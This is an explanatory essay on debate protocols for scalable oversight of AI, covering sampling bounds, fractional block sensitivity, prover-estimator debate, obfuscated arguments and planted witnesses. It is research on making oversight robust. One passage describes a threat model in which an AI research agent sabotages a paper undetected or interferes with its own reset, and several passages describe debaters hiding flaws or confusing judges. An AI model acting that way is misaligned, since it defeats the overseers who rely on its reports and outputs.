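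Questions of human judgement are harder still, but when the number of cases is small, the complete list of answers can be the certificate. Suppose Alice claims that no two clauses of a 400-clause contract conflict. A person would need 665 hours to check all 79,800 pairs at half a minute each. In a debate, Alice predicts the answer for every pair, Bob disputes one, and a person checks only that pair.

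No such list is possible for the claim that none of the function's 2^64 inputs leads to a value that people would say the specification forbids. A certificate is a message from a single prover, so by the earlier lower bound the judge would have to ask about a third of all the cases. The parties can try to replace people's judgement with a rule, such as "an order is empty if and only if its total quantity is zero", and ask for a proof that the code follows the rule. People then have to accept the rule for every order, including strange ones they have not thought of. If no one can state a rule that people will accept, Alice may still defend the weaker claim that few inputs go wrong.

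## Asking whether there are few exceptions instead of none

If Alice can't find a certificate, she can weaken her claim. She can argue that at most 1% of inputs make the function return a value the specification forbids, instead of arguing that none do. A few hundred random checks can test this, however many inputs there are. But the weaker claim may not answer the question the user cares about.

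### What a random sample can find

Suppose a judge checks 100 of 10,000 items, chosen at random. The chance of missing every exception depends on how many there are:

| Exceptions among 10,000 items | Chance that 100 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If a fraction ε of a very large set is bad, n random checks miss all the bad items with probability (1 − ε)^n. About 3/ε checks reduce this to 5%. So 300 checks without a bad result are good evidence that fewer than 1% of inputs go wrong, whether there are a million inputs or 2^64. Sampling is nearly useless for showing that nothing goes wrong. At the same 5% level, a billion random runs without a crash rule out only crash rates above three in a billion, so up to about 55 billion of the 2^64 inputs could still cause a crash.

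Alice also has to fix her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues ensure this by having the prover first send a hash of all its questions and answers. The verifier then checks the prover's answers at random positions against the oracle. If more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, a verifier that makes 2/ε checks fails to find a wrong one at most 14% of the time. For ε = 5%, that takes 40 checks.

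Uniform sampling works badly when some answers matter much more than others. It also needs items that a person can judge directly, and many subclaims are too big for that. A debate can deal with both problems if the parties can measure how much the conclusion depends on each answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies find that a drug works. She lists the studies and says "yes" for 66 and "no" for 33. If her claim is false, at most 49 studies support the drug, so at least 17 of her 66 "yes" answers are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can choose one of the 66 at random, and the probability that he picks a false answer is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

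If she says "yes" for only 50 of the 99, one false "yes" is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it with a random pick.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, puts a number on this difference. It depends on the rule that combines the subclaims (here, "most of them are true") and on the answers that Alice gives. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if changing all of them reverses the conclusion. There are two ways to define ρ:

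- Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. ρ is the largest possible sum of all the weights.
- Give each answer i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

The two definitions are a linear optimisation problem and its dual, so they always give the same number. The first describes how a liar can reverse the conclusion while spreading the errors as thinly as possible. If the liar picks a block at random with probability proportional to w_B, each single answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ, and no other way of spreading the errors achieves a smaller maximum. The second describes where the opponent should look. If Bob picks answer i with probability t_i/ρ, his choice falls in any given sensitive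 block with probability at least 1/ρ.

For example, suppose Alice says that all three of her subclaims are true and the rule is a majority vote. The conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least two of them. If each of the three pairs of answers gets weight 1/2, the total is 1.5, and the two pairs containing any given answer have a combined weight of 1. If each answer gets weight 1/2 instead, the total is again 1.5, and each pair of answers has a combined weight of 1. The two totals match, so ρ = 1.5. If the conclusion is false, an answer picked uniformly at random is therefore false with probability at least 2/3.

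Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the same quantity "stability". If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

### Witnesses, universal claims and majorities

The usual rule for an existential claim is OR, which is true if at least one subclaim is true. For a universal claim it is AND, which is true only if all of them are. The definition gives these values for q subclaims:

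| Alice's claim | Where the error can be if she is wrong | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| OR is true, through one named witness | Only in the witness | 1 |
| OR is false | In any of the q subclaims | q |
| AND is true | In any of the q subclaims | q |
| AND is false, through one counterexample | Only in the counterexample | 1 |
| Majority, two thirds in favour | In at least a quarter of the "yes" answers | 4 |
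| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | In any of the 50 "yes" answers | 50 |

When Alice names one witness and answers "no" for everything else, changing her answer about the witness is the only change that makes the OR false. That answer is the only sensitive block, so Bob puts all his weight on it. When she says that all q parts of an AND are true, each answer is a sensitive block by itself. Each block can have a weight of 1 without breaking the rule, so the total is q, and Bob can do no better than to pick evenly among them.

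This quantifies the asymmetry between the two sides. For the eight-byte function, ρ is 1 for the claim "this input crashes it" and 2^64 for the claim "no input crashes it".

A majority lies in between. With a large number of subclaims and a share s in favour, ρ is about s/(s − 1/2). This is 2 for a unanimous vote, 4 for two thirds, 6 for 60% and 11 for 55%. (For exactly 66 of 99 it is 66/17, or about 3.9.)

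The weights can be uneven. Suppose all 99 studies used the same blood test, and Alice's conclusion depends on the test being reliable and on a majority of 66 studies. The blood test then has a weight of 1 and each supporting study a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 4.9. Bob should pick the blood test 20% of the time and each supporting study about 1% of the time. An even sample of the 100 answers would pick the blood test only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues measure tolerance by the share of answers that can be wrong, and this argument has zero tolerance by that measure because one wrong answer can overturn it. Li and colleagues point out that the even-sampling condition is a special case of their own.

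### A debate with a limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues base a debate protocol on this number. Before the debate, the parties agree on the combining rule, the number of rounds d and a limit on ρ.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she has already stated, she loses.
3. Bob works out ρ for the rule at her answers. If it is above the limit, he objects that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.
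4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using the weights t_i. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

Bob can't win at step 3 with a false objection, because the judge's computer can repeat the calculation from Alice's stated answers.

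The protocol requires Bob to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights, but not to know which subclaim is false. This counters the trick of splitting a claim into parts that nobody can check. For example, the false claim that 8051 has no factor in any of four ranges is an AND with ρ = 4, so the debater who makes it loses immediately if the limit is 3. If the limit is 4, his opponent has at least a one in four chance each round of picking a range that contains a factor.

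8053 is prime, but a debater who argues this in the same way also loses when the limit is 3. The protocol rejects sensitive arguments whether or not their conclusions are true. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since an argument made of fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion if one changed judgement can overturn it. But an argument for a true majority of 50 out of 99 fails for the same reason. The parties can raise the limit to 50 so that the protocol accepts this argument, but then they need many more debates to catch a liar.

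### Why it works, and why nothing cheaper does

An honest Alice always wins if, in every round, she can find a split within the limit and knows the right answer to each subclaim. If her original answer is false, she loses each debate with probability at least ρ^−d, regardless of her strategy or computing power.

For the proof, suppose Alice's current claim is false and she has passed the checks in steps 2 and 3. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have produced the correct conclusion. Correcting all her wrong answers at once would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round. If this happens d times in a row, the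 person at the end disagrees with her.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a liar loses at least one debate in 64, so 191 debates catch her 95% of the time. In theory, an honest Alice who argues well never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied or argued badly. In practice, she will sometimes mispredict what the person says at the end. If that happens in 1% of debates, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191. Her 1% loss rate is also close to the liar's 1.6%, so telling them apart reliably would take thousands of debates. The protocol therefore needs either very accurate predictions of human judgement or a small ρ^d.

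Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They assume a strong checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit. It may ask the oracle m questions, including Bob's own. If the sensitivity at every branching point is ρ, there is always another set of human answers that reverses the conclusion, and the checker detects the change with probability at most m/ρ^d.

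For example, suppose 50 of 99 studies support the drug and, in a single round, the checker looks at ten of the 50. At least one of the 50 has at most a 20% chance of being among the ten. If that study were worthless, the supporting studies would no longer be a majority, but at least 80% of the time the checker would see nothing unusual.

To be right with probability 1 − ε in both situations, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 58. For the claim that none of N answers is "yes", ρ is N, and a checker that may be wrong a third of the time needs at least N/3 questions, the same bound as for a single prover. The result assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything.

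### The cost of nested claims

Suppose every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate has three rounds, so there are 1,000 questions at the bottom.

| Kind of argument at every level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates needed to catch a false claim 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal claims | 10 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Two-thirds majorities (rounding ρ to 4) | 4 | 64 | 191 |
| Named witnesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

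For nested universal claims, the protocol would take more work than putting all 1,000 questions to people. For majorities, its advantage grows with the size of the tree. With 99 subclaims per claim instead of ten, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom, and ρ³ is still about 64.

Real arguments mix these forms. Li and colleagues state their guarantee for a single limit that applies in every round, so one universal step would force the parties to set the limit at 10 throughout, and the guarantee would fall to one in 1,000. The following is a derivation from their proof, not a result they state:

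1. Let the parties set a separate limit for each round, ρ₁ for the first, ρ₂ for the second, and so on.
2. The proof handles one round at a time. If Alice's claim is false at the start of round k and she passes the checks, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ_k.
3. Multiplying over the rounds, Alice loses with probability at least 1/(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_d).

The lower bound also works one level at a time, so the same product replaces ρ^d there if every claim at level k has sensitivity at least ρ_k.

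A claim of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z" might have ten options at each level. If Alice says it is true, she names an x (ρ = 1), defends all ten values of y (ρ = 10), and names a z for the one Bob picks (ρ = 1), for a product of 10. If she says it is false, she defends all ten values of x, names one y, and defends all ten values of z, for a product of 100. The work of checking a nested claim is therefore the product of the numbers of options at the levels where the claimant has to rule everything out. Only the weight on the named option matters here, so Alice doesn't need to know the truth about the other nine, provided the rules hold Bob to the weights.

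The derivation also shows that asking several people the same question lowers ρ only at the lower level. Suppose Alice claims that all 10,000 modules of a system are free of backdoors, and supports the claim for each module with many independent reviews, two thirds of them favourable. The reviews bring ρ down to 4 at the lower level, but it is still 10,000 at the upper level because one bad module makes the claim false. The product of the two is 40,000.

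### When "few" is a fair substitute for "none"

Asking whether there are few exceptions is reasonable if a small number of them would not change what the user does. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In that case, only a system's average behaviour matters, over a period long enough to collect more data and retrain it.

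Literature reviews usually pass this test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, up to a sixth of all studies could have critical flaws and a majority would still support it. They expect ρ to be small wherever people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. The flaws don't have to be independent, since ρ allows for the worst pattern of errors. But a mistake that many studies share, such as a faulty blood test, has to appear in the argument as its own subclaim.

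A low error rate can be enough for safety if an AI system needs many bad actions to do serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for an AI agent that does safety research inside an isolated data centre. In this argument, training by debate keeps the agent's error rate below some ε, and the agent needs at least Z bad actions to sabotage a research paper without detection. Suppose a project takes 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 50. The agent then makes about ten errors per project, which is too few for undetected sabotage even if every error is deliberate. After five projects it would have made about 50, which could be enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the developer to reset the agent and the data centre between projects so that errors can't add up, and they note that the agent might interfere with the reset.

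They say explicitly that the argument fails when a few errors can cause great harm, and they think this is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. A low-stakes setting may not be safe either. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps and things still go badly wrong because people don't understand any of the steps.

A claim that exceptions are rare doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a single eight-byte input unlocks the system, the claim that fewer than 1% of inputs misbehave is true, and 300 random checks will confirm it, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A low error rate is also not enough when a bug can destroy a spacecraft in the one second when a rare condition arises. In both cases the parties need the original universal claim, with a certificate if anyone can find one. An online shop can refund one order in a thousand,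 so the error rate may be all its owner wants to know.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, since these usually need every step to be right, and keep debate for the fuzzier ones. They call it an "optimistic hope" that all the questions that matter fall into one group or the other. Chen and colleagues list as an open question how many realistic oversight tasks can tolerate errors.

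### Beyond black-box judgement

The lower bound applies only to protocols that treat human judgement as a black box, so Li and colleagues conclude that protocols for more sensitive arguments will have to relax that assumption. They doubt that the methods of the single-prover protocols can be adapted to people, but leave open whether a milder assumption would be enough. They also wonder whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, since in their protocol he only calculates weights and picks at random.

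Chen and colleagues give an example in which extra structure in the oracle lets the verifier ask it only one question, even when every answer in the computation matters. They assume that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, which anyone can also query at points that don't correspond to real questions. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If even one of the prover's answers is wrong, F differs from the true polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier almost certainly detects the error.

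Chen and colleagues are thinking of databases, and see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, but the value at a new point may depend on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. No one can supply such values for human judgement, because people can judge only real cases.

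## When neither side can produce a witness

Sometimes none of these methods works. Suppose neither debater has an input that crashes the eight-byte function, nobody can prove that there is none, and knowing that crashes are rare isn't enough. The judge still has to give a verdict, and the rules of the debate determine which kind of mistake the judge will tend to make.

### The default verdict

The default verdict determines which side loses when neither debater can prove its case. Every set of rules has one, even if no one chose it.

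In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks which one to continue with. Suppose Alice claims that none of 1,000 cases is a witness, and in each of three rounds she splits the remaining cases into ten equal groups and Bob picks one. If one case is a witness but neither debater knows which, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, so the judge accepts Alice's false claim 999 times out of 1,000.

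Debate with a witness also favors the side that claims nothing exists. The debater who says that a witness exists has to name one and loses if it can't, so the debate treats a witness that nobody can find as nonexistent. If the rules instead require a certificate from the debater who claims absence, they favor the other side, because a true claim of absence fails when nobody can find the certificate.

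| Rules | Who loses if neither side has anything to show | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate, opponent picks the subclaim | The debater who says that a witness exists | Accepting a false claim of absence |
| Debate with a witness | The debater who says that a witness exists | Accepting a false claim of absence |
| Debate over a certificate | The debater who says that none exists | Rejecting a true claim of absence |
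| Debate with a low limit on ρ | The debater who says that none exists | Rejecting a true claim of absence |
| Prover-estimator debate, with the prover claiming absence | The prover | Rejecting a true claim of absence |

The better default depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a witness exists although nobody has found it. Accepting the claim of absence costs p × L on average, where L is the damage from an undiscovered witness. Rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R on average, where R is the cost of rejecting a true claim. Suppose the claim is that no input crashes a program, p is 1%, and delaying the release costs $5,000. If a crash would stop a payment system and cost $2 million, accepting costs $20,000 on average and rejecting costs $4,950, so the claim should lose by default. If a crash would cost a photo-sharing site $10,000, accepting costs $100 on average, so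 the claim should win.

The judge could also declare a draw, but draws change how the debaters behave. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay about scoring debates, suggests letting the judge say "I don't know" and either giving neither debater a reward or splitting it. The essay also quotes a warning from Vojtech Kovarik about a debater who notices a fatal flaw in the other's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if confusion makes both debaters lose. A draw should therefore not reduce the debaters' combined reward, although a debater who expects to lose then has a reason to confuse the judge.

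### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that debaters would not benefit from obfuscated arguments. The prover, Alice, makes a claim and splits it into parts. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, without identifying which one is false.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A computer draws a random answer with that probability, and Alice receives a small prize if it matches hers.
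2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the answer to one depends on the answers to others.
4. The computer draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and applies the combining rule, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
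5. Alice picks one subclaim, usually the one where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice gains or loses the difference between the person's answer and Bob's probability, by the same rule.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the prize in step 1 is 1/256 of a point. The differences in the three rounds have weights 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the difference in step 6 has weight 1.

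This growth protects an honest Alice. Suppose ρ is 4 and there is only one round, so the prize is 1/16. Alice truthfully answers "yes", and Bob says 80% when he should say 100%. She then loses a fifth of the prize on average, or 0.0125 points. She says his number is too low. If Bob now gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, the combining rule gives "yes", and she gains a quarter of the gap between 80% and 100%, or 0.05 points. To avoid that, Bob has to give the subclaims probabilities that produce "no" 20% of the time. Because ρ is 4, at least one of them must then be wrong by 5 percentage points or more. Alice picks that one, the person contradicts Bob, and she again gains 0.05 points. Either way, Bob loses four times as much as he saved by saying 80%.

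### Why hiding one false range earns nothing

Now suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime and splits its possible factors into q ranges, as in the 8051 example. Both debaters know that the claim is false, but neither knows which range contains the factor. (For simplicity, assume that only one does.)

Bob says the probability of the number being prime is 0, and gives each range a 1/q chance of containing the factor. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. The range she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's probability for it is wrong by only 1/q. When she splits that range again, he gives each smaller range a chance of 1/q². With ten ranges per split, his errors over three rounds are 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

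Even these small errors earn Alice nothing on average. After three rounds, Bob is 99.9% sure that the remaining range contains no factor. If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 points in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the other one.

If Alice knew where the factor was, she could steer to that range, say that 99.9% is too high, and gain almost a full point. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If she is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

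### The theorem

Theorem 6.1 gives the protocol's guarantee, where n is the length of the question and η is an error allowance that the designer chooses.

- **Completeness.** Suppose some available Alice can answer the question and all its subclaims correctly, except on a share γ of questions. Suppose also that her splits have sensitivity of at most ρ, except on a share γ. Then, on all but a share 2γ of questions, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
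- **Soundness.** For every Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings below a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the share of questions that she answers correctly. Bob's strategy is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), and each of its gates may call on Alice's own strategy.

If Alice always gives the wrong answer, she therefore earns at most η, even if she uses subclaims that nobody can check. Setting η to ε/ρ^(d+1) gives her an incentive to be honest. If each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, and Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his, her best strategy gives wrong answers on less than a fraction 5ε of questions.

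Bob's size grows quickly with q because he keeps track of all 2^q combinations of answers. If three subclaims all support the conclusion under a majority rule, ρ = 1.5. With three rounds, the prize is about 0.2, and η could be 0.02. The bound on Bob's size is then about 35 million times the length of the question, multiplied by an unknown constant. With ten subclaims and the same η, the figure is about 240 trillion instead of 35 million. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a real estimator might be far smaller.

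The proof also doesn't provide an efficient way to build Bob. It starts with an estimator that considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers, the proof moves his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, until no such test works. This takes at most about 2^q/δ² corrections, where δ is the smallest difference that counts, so Bob's size is limited. But each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so training would have to find such a Bob by other means. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the problem of proving that the exponential-time step is necessary or finding reasonable assumptions that would avoid it.

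In theory, the newer protocol by Li and colleagues is the better choice, because it covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. In their protocol, Bob's honest play works on every question, whatever strategy Alice uses. The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy there depends on Alice's.

### What the July 2026 correction changed

The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, requiring errors to shrink at every split. If each of Bob's probabilities was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were, the probability of the conclusion had to be within ρε, with ρ below 1. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes noted that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate.

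The corrected version allows for Bob making several subclaims wrong together. Suppose three true subclaims support a conclusion by majority vote. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if Bob makes a random pair of them wrong 15% of the time, each subclaim is still wrong only 10% of the time, and the majority is wrong 15% of the time. The error has grown by a factor of 1.5, which is the fractional block sensitivity of this vote. The corrected paper uses fractional block sensitivity to measure stability. It is at least 1 whenever the answers can affect the conclusion, so the protocol now has to allow for growing errors.

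The payments changed as a result. In the main theorem in 2025, they grew by a factor of 8/ε per round, or 80 for ε = 10%. With three rounds, an honest Alice's prize would have been about one 41-millionth of a point, compared with 1/256 under the corrected rules if ρ = 4. The bound on Bob's size increased, however, with 2^(3q) replacing 2^(2q).

### True claims of absence earn almost nothing too

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest Alice can fail to win when her only argument is that none of many cases is a witness, because that argument may not be stable.

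Suppose Alice correctly claims that none of 1,000 cases is a witness, and in each of three rounds she splits the remaining cases into ten groups. Her conclusion holds only if no group contains a witness, so ρ = q = 10. The guaranteed prize, 1/q^(d+1), is 1/10,000 of a point, compared with 1/256 for an argument of the same depth with ρ = 4. To tell her apart from a liar, η has to be smaller than 1/10,000, which multiplies the bound on Bob's size by more than 100 million.

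If the designer sets the payments for ρ = 4 anyway, Bob can behave as though exactly one case were a witness. He assigns the same probabilities as in the factoring example, and they are consistent in every round. An honest Alice gains 0.001 points at the end of each debate. A liar hiding one witness also gains 0.001 points in 999 debates out of 1,000, and the two records differ only when a debate ends at the witness.

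Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training on such claims takes about as many debates as it would if Bob picked subclaims at random. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the protocol did not solve the examples in the original report on obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since it is easy to defeat dishonest arguments by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated, but hard to do so without also ignoring true arguments with the same structure.

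AISI adds that most practical arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may restate a vague question more precisely before gathering evidence, and a mistake there undermines everything that follows. The 2025 theorems assume such steps are known to everyone, including the estimator. AISI calls this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### A first attempt at training

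Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models as the prover and the estimator, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages of several thousand words. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the answers of stronger models, which stood in for the human judge. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, using its rewards.

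Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With a one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

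Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. The limitations they list suggest a simpler explanation. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover got no direct training in how to split a claim. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that models of this size can't play the game, but it provides little evidence about much stronger models.

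### Planted witnesses

When a debater says "I searched and found nothing", the judge wants to know whether the search would have found a witness if one existed. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish cases where the debaters would know where a flaw was from cases where they would not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way to do this with planted witnesses.

Suppose Alice claims that a large number has no factor in any of her ranges. Instead of attacking one of them, Bob can test her:

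1. He picks two large primes and multiplies them. He now has a number whose factors he knows.
2. He asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether this number has a factor in a certain range.
3. If the copy gives a wrong answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own number, where he can show the factor and win.
4. If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to go back and attack one of Alice's original subclaims.

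The judge can also use the test to estimate how much evidence a failed search provides. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a witness exists, and Alice finds 19 of 20 planted ones. If the planted witnesses are as hard to find as a real one, she would miss a real one about 5% of the time. If she reports finding no real witness, the probability that one exists falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.5), or about 5%. If she finds none of the planted witnesses, her failed search provides no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

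The method requires Bob to be able to produce a problem together with its hidden solution, even when he could not solve such problems himself. It also requires that Alice cannot tell the planted problems from the real one, since otherwise she could answer the planted ones honestly and lie only about the real one.

Some problems fail the first condition. For example, a problem might give a text and ask for a second text such that a cryptographic hash of the two together begins with 100 zero bits. Anyone can check a solution with one computation. To plant one, however, Bob has to find a pair of texts that works, which would take about 10^30 attempts because the hash behaves like a random function. "Proof of work" puzzles are designed to behave this way.

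Planting becomes easy if the problem also specifies the hash that the two texts should produce. Bob picks both texts at random, computes their hash, and publishes the first text and the hash. Without the second text, nobody can feasibly tell this hash from a random one. The post suggests that planting works when whoever sets the problem can choose the required output. For a logical formula, Bob can choose the truth values first and then place the negations so that every clause is true. To plant a group of mutual friends in a network, he can add the missing links.

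The post also considers a more general recipe, in which Bob picks a problem and a possible solution at random. If the solution works, he asks for a solution, and if it doesn't, he asks for something that fails the same check, so he always has an answer to his own question. For example, he can draw a random network and a random route through it, then ask for a short route if his has at most k links and a long one otherwise. But the recipe only matches the real questions if those include both kinds of question, and Alice would then have to solve long-route problems, which no bounded debater can be expected to do.

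A reader of the post objected that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know" to every planted question. It could also tell Bob's planted numbers from the original if Alice had made up the original and knew its factors, because it wouldn't know the factors of Bob's. According to the reply, the protocol does need an extra assumption, that the planted and real problems are similarly hard, but nobody knew how to state it in a useful form. Under that assumption, repeated "I don't know" answers would be evidence that Alice can't reliably answer the original question either.

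For now, planted witnesses work best when someone outside the debate can vouch that they resemble the real ones the debaters are looking for. For example, if the debate is about bugs of a familiar type, an engineer can plant bugs copied from past incidents.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Software testers have long used the same idea under the name error seeding. Someone adds known bugs to a program, and testers who don't know where the planted bugs are look for bugs of any kind. The share of planted bugs they find is an estimate of the share of real bugs they find.

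Suppose an engineer plants 50 bugs, and the testers find 40 of them along with 24 real ones. They found 80% of the planted bugs, so the program probably had about 24/0.8 = 30 real bugs, and about six remain. The estimate is too low if planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. If the testers caught only 40% of the real bugs, the program had about 60, and about 36 remain.

For a claim of absence, the testers would have found no real bugs. The estimate of remaining bugs is then zero whatever share of the planted bugs they found, so that share matters more. Testers who find 80% of planted bugs would miss a single real bug 20% of the time. Lowering this to 1% would take testers who find 99% of planted bugs, or several independent teams. Three teams that each find 80% would all miss the same bug 0.8% of the time if their misses were unrelated, but the misses are probably related if the teams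 all use the same tools.

### Search contests

Many claims of absence are about quality, such as "there is no shorter delivery route than this one". For these claims, a debater can make progress without finding the best answer. One reply in the comments on planted witnesses proposes giving Bob more resources than Alice, then settling the matter by checking whether the answer depends on who has more.

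Suppose Alice claims that no delivery route is shorter than her 412 km one, and Bob searches with ten times her budget. If he finds a 405 km route, that route is a witness that her claim is false. Alice then searches with ten times his budget. If she finds a 404 km route and further increases bring no improvement, the judge can reasonably conclude that no much shorter route exists, though this is still unproven. If the winner keeps changing as the budget grows, the judge should not accept either answer yet. The user can easily limit the computation by setting the last budget according to what a better route would be worth.

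The method fails when a search shows no partial progress. A debater who has tried a billion candidate factors without success has nothing better to show than one who has tried a thousand. For a product of two 308-digit primes, trying 10^20 candidates covers less than one part in 10^280 of the possible factors. Letting Bob try a thousand times as many would not change the result, and a judge who took this as evidence that no factor exists would wrongly conclude that the number was prime. The same reply describes the gap between having nothing and having a factor as extremely wide, and suggests that researchers would need to show that such gaps come with extra structure a debater can use. Factoring has such structure, since Bob can plant factors, but the hash puzzle has the gap and no easy way to plant anything.

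Searching for a crash that only one input in 2^64 triggers is like factoring if testers can only run the program. If they can also see how close each run came to the crash, for example how near an index came to the end of a table, the search is more like the delivery routes example. Before relying on a contest, the parties should therefore check whether larger budgets have produced gradual improvements on similar problems.

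### Letting a debater concede

In an ordinary debate, a debater with nothing true left to say still gains by saying something false, because losing later is no worse than losing immediately. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule that makes conceding the better choice. After each statement, the judge decides whether it refutes the previous one, assuming that the new statement won't itself be refuted. If the judge decides that it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the debater whose statement was refuted loses 2. Conceding scores 0. The debate may end at random after each turn.

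The penalty for a refuted lie has to be larger than the reward for telling it. Suppose a false refutation earns 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer. If the opponent always refutes the lie when it can and the penalty is 1 point, the lie scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2 points it scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so conceding is better. But if opponents refute only 40% of the lies they have a chance to answer, lying scores 0.28 points on average even with the larger penalty. With that penalty, they have to refute more than 56% for conceding to be better.

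When neither side has a witness, conceding gives the judge information that an invented argument would hide. Bob can say without penalty that he has found no crashing input. But Alice's claim that none exists then stands, so whoever spoke first wins by default. The parties would still have to decide who should speak first.

The proposal assumes that every bad argument has a flaw someone can describe to the judge. This extends Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome violates people's values, there is always a way to explain to them why it is bad. Obfuscated arguments cause trouble even though they satisfy the proposal's assumption. "83 divides 8051" clearly describes a flaw, but a debater has to find the 83 first. A commenter on the essay made this requirement explicit by adding a second assumption, that the debaters can find a flaw whenever one exists. This second assumption fails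 when neither bounded debater has a witness.

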